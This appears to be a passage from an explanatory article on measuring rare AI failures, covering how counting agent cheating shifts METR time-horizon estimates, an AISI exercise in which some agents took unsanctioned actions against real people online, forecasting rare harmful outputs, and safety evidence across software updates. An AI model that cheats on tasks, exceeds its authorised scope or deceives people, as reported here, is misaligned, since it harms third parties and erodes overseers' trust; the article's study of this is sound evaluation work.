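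| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The first interval contains neither of the other two estimates. It covers the uncertainty from having a limited set of tasks when cheating is scored as failure. The choice of scoring rule changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

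Running more tasks would not settle how to count cheating. Suppose an agent solves 10 of 20 tasks honestly, cheats on 6 and fails 4. Its success rate is 50 percent if cheating counts as failure, 71 percent if the tasks it cheated on are excluded, and 80 percent if cheating counts as success. The exact confidence intervals for these rates overlap widely, but with a thousand times as many tasks and the same proportions, they would no longer overlap. The right rule depends on the purpose. Counting cheating as failure suits someone who wants to know whether the agent does honest work, but it may understate what the agent can do.

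### Ten runs in 122

Violation rates have the same difficulty, and the test conditions matter even more. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. The table gives exact 95 percent intervals for the rate per run.

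| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 10.0–36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.1–14.9% |
| Five others together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8.0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.0–14.6% |

The overall rate depends on how many runs each model had. If AISI had given every model the same number, Mythos 5 would have had a seventh of the runs instead of more than a third, and the overall rate would probably have been lower.

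The runs were also not independent, because later agents found and used accounts and files that one agent had left behind. If this dependence halved the effective sample size, the overall interval would be about 3 to 18 percent. The 10 runs contained 19 unsanctioned actions in total.

The test conditions were deliberately permissive. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters. Some prompts wrongly led agents to believe that they had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the task, though agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. Nobody had specifically told the agents not to deceive people. The rate in ordinary use could be far lower than the 8.2 percent measured here, because the public versions of the models have filters and most users give them other tasks. AISI says that it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour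 is elsewhere, and it has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A developer may test a model on a thousand requests before release, and users may then send it billions. Even if none of the thousand leads to a harmful answer, the rule of three still allows up to 3,000 failures per million requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each request by estimating its elicitation probability, the probability that the model responds to it with a specified harmful output. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that the model refuses a hundred times may still produce that output once in a million attempts.

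They then study how the worst request gets worse as the number of requests grows. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n reaches or exceeds. For large n, their model is

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are positive constants. They estimate both from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set and extend the curve. The formula comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in large samples behave under fairly general conditions. In effect, each tenfold increase in requests multiplies the exponent of the probability by a constant factor. In the table, a developer has 1,000 test requests, and the columns compare forecasts for factors of 0.7 and 0.8 from there on.

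| Requests | Worst elicitation probability, factor 0.7 | Worst elicitation probability, factor 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 0.006% | 0.006% |
| 10,000 | 0.11% | 0.04% |
| 100,000 | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.6% | 0.7% |

The factor is estimated from only ten observations, and a small error in it changes the forecast for a million requests fivefold. Low probabilities also add up over many requests. If each of 500,000 requests has a 0.001 percent probability of eliciting a harmful output, the probability of at least one harmful output is 99 percent.

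Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they generated 100,000 requests and used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 percent across all settings. The average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the transformed probabilities of all the requests used for the forecast.

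The forecasts were off by a factor of 50 on average, but 72 percent were within a factor of ten, so the other 28 percent missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Many of these errors probably concern probabilities so small that the difference hardly matters, since the average absolute errors were all below 0.02. Underestimates are the dangerous errors, and the method produced them in 34 percent of its forecasts, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method. In a separate test of misaligned actions, such as choosing an option that gives the model more power, the average absolute error was 0.05. It rose to 0.14 on the questions where a developer would need a forecast, those where no test prompt had made the misaligned choice more likely than not.

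The method gives no interval and no failure probability δ, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. They also assume that test requests and later requests come from the same distribution, although real attackers adapt to the model. Their largest test extrapolated over three orders of magnitude, whereas a forecast from a thousand requests to a billion spans six. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses another practical limit, the computation needed to estimate a small elicitation probability for each request. It samples from a version of the model steered towards harmful outputs and corrects for the steering with importance weights. A tail forecast that predicts trouble is a good reason to delay a release, but a reassuring forecast is weaker evidence than a bound.

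### A new version restarts the count

A software update creates a different policy, so bounds from the old version's runs do not apply to the new one. In AISI's exercise, models had very different violation rates under the same conditions. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier generations of models, and admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

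Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, because splitting them would leave too few for a precise comparison. The pooled rate measures how the service has affected road safety so far, but it is less informative about the latest release, which might be better or worse than the average. Human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. To show that a new version has a lower rate, Waymo would need to drive it about 14 million miles without such a crash. Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so this would take less than a month if every car ran the new version. A similar test for fatalities would require 275 million miles on the new version, which would take about 16 months, and the software would have to stay the same throughout.

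Evidence about an old version can still count for a new one if the two can be shown to behave alike. An engineer could replay a random sample of recorded drives and check whether the new software makes every decision the same way. If it does so in all of 3,000 independent drives, then at δ = 0.05 the new version acts differently in at most 0.1 percent of drives, and its violation rate under the same conditions differs from the old version's by at most the same amount. This works for small updates to predictable software. A retrained language model words nearly every answer differently, so an engineer would find many changes in the replay but couldn't tell from it which ones matter.

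Developers often release a system in stages and use a good record at one stage to justify the next. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes an analysis of this practice by Bishop and colleagues, who call it confidence bootstrapping. They consider it inevitable and offer a conservative Bayesian method for limiting the risk during the rollout. To use such a method, the operator must state in advance how much confidence in the old version carries over to the new one, and cannot calculate this from miles that only the old version drove.
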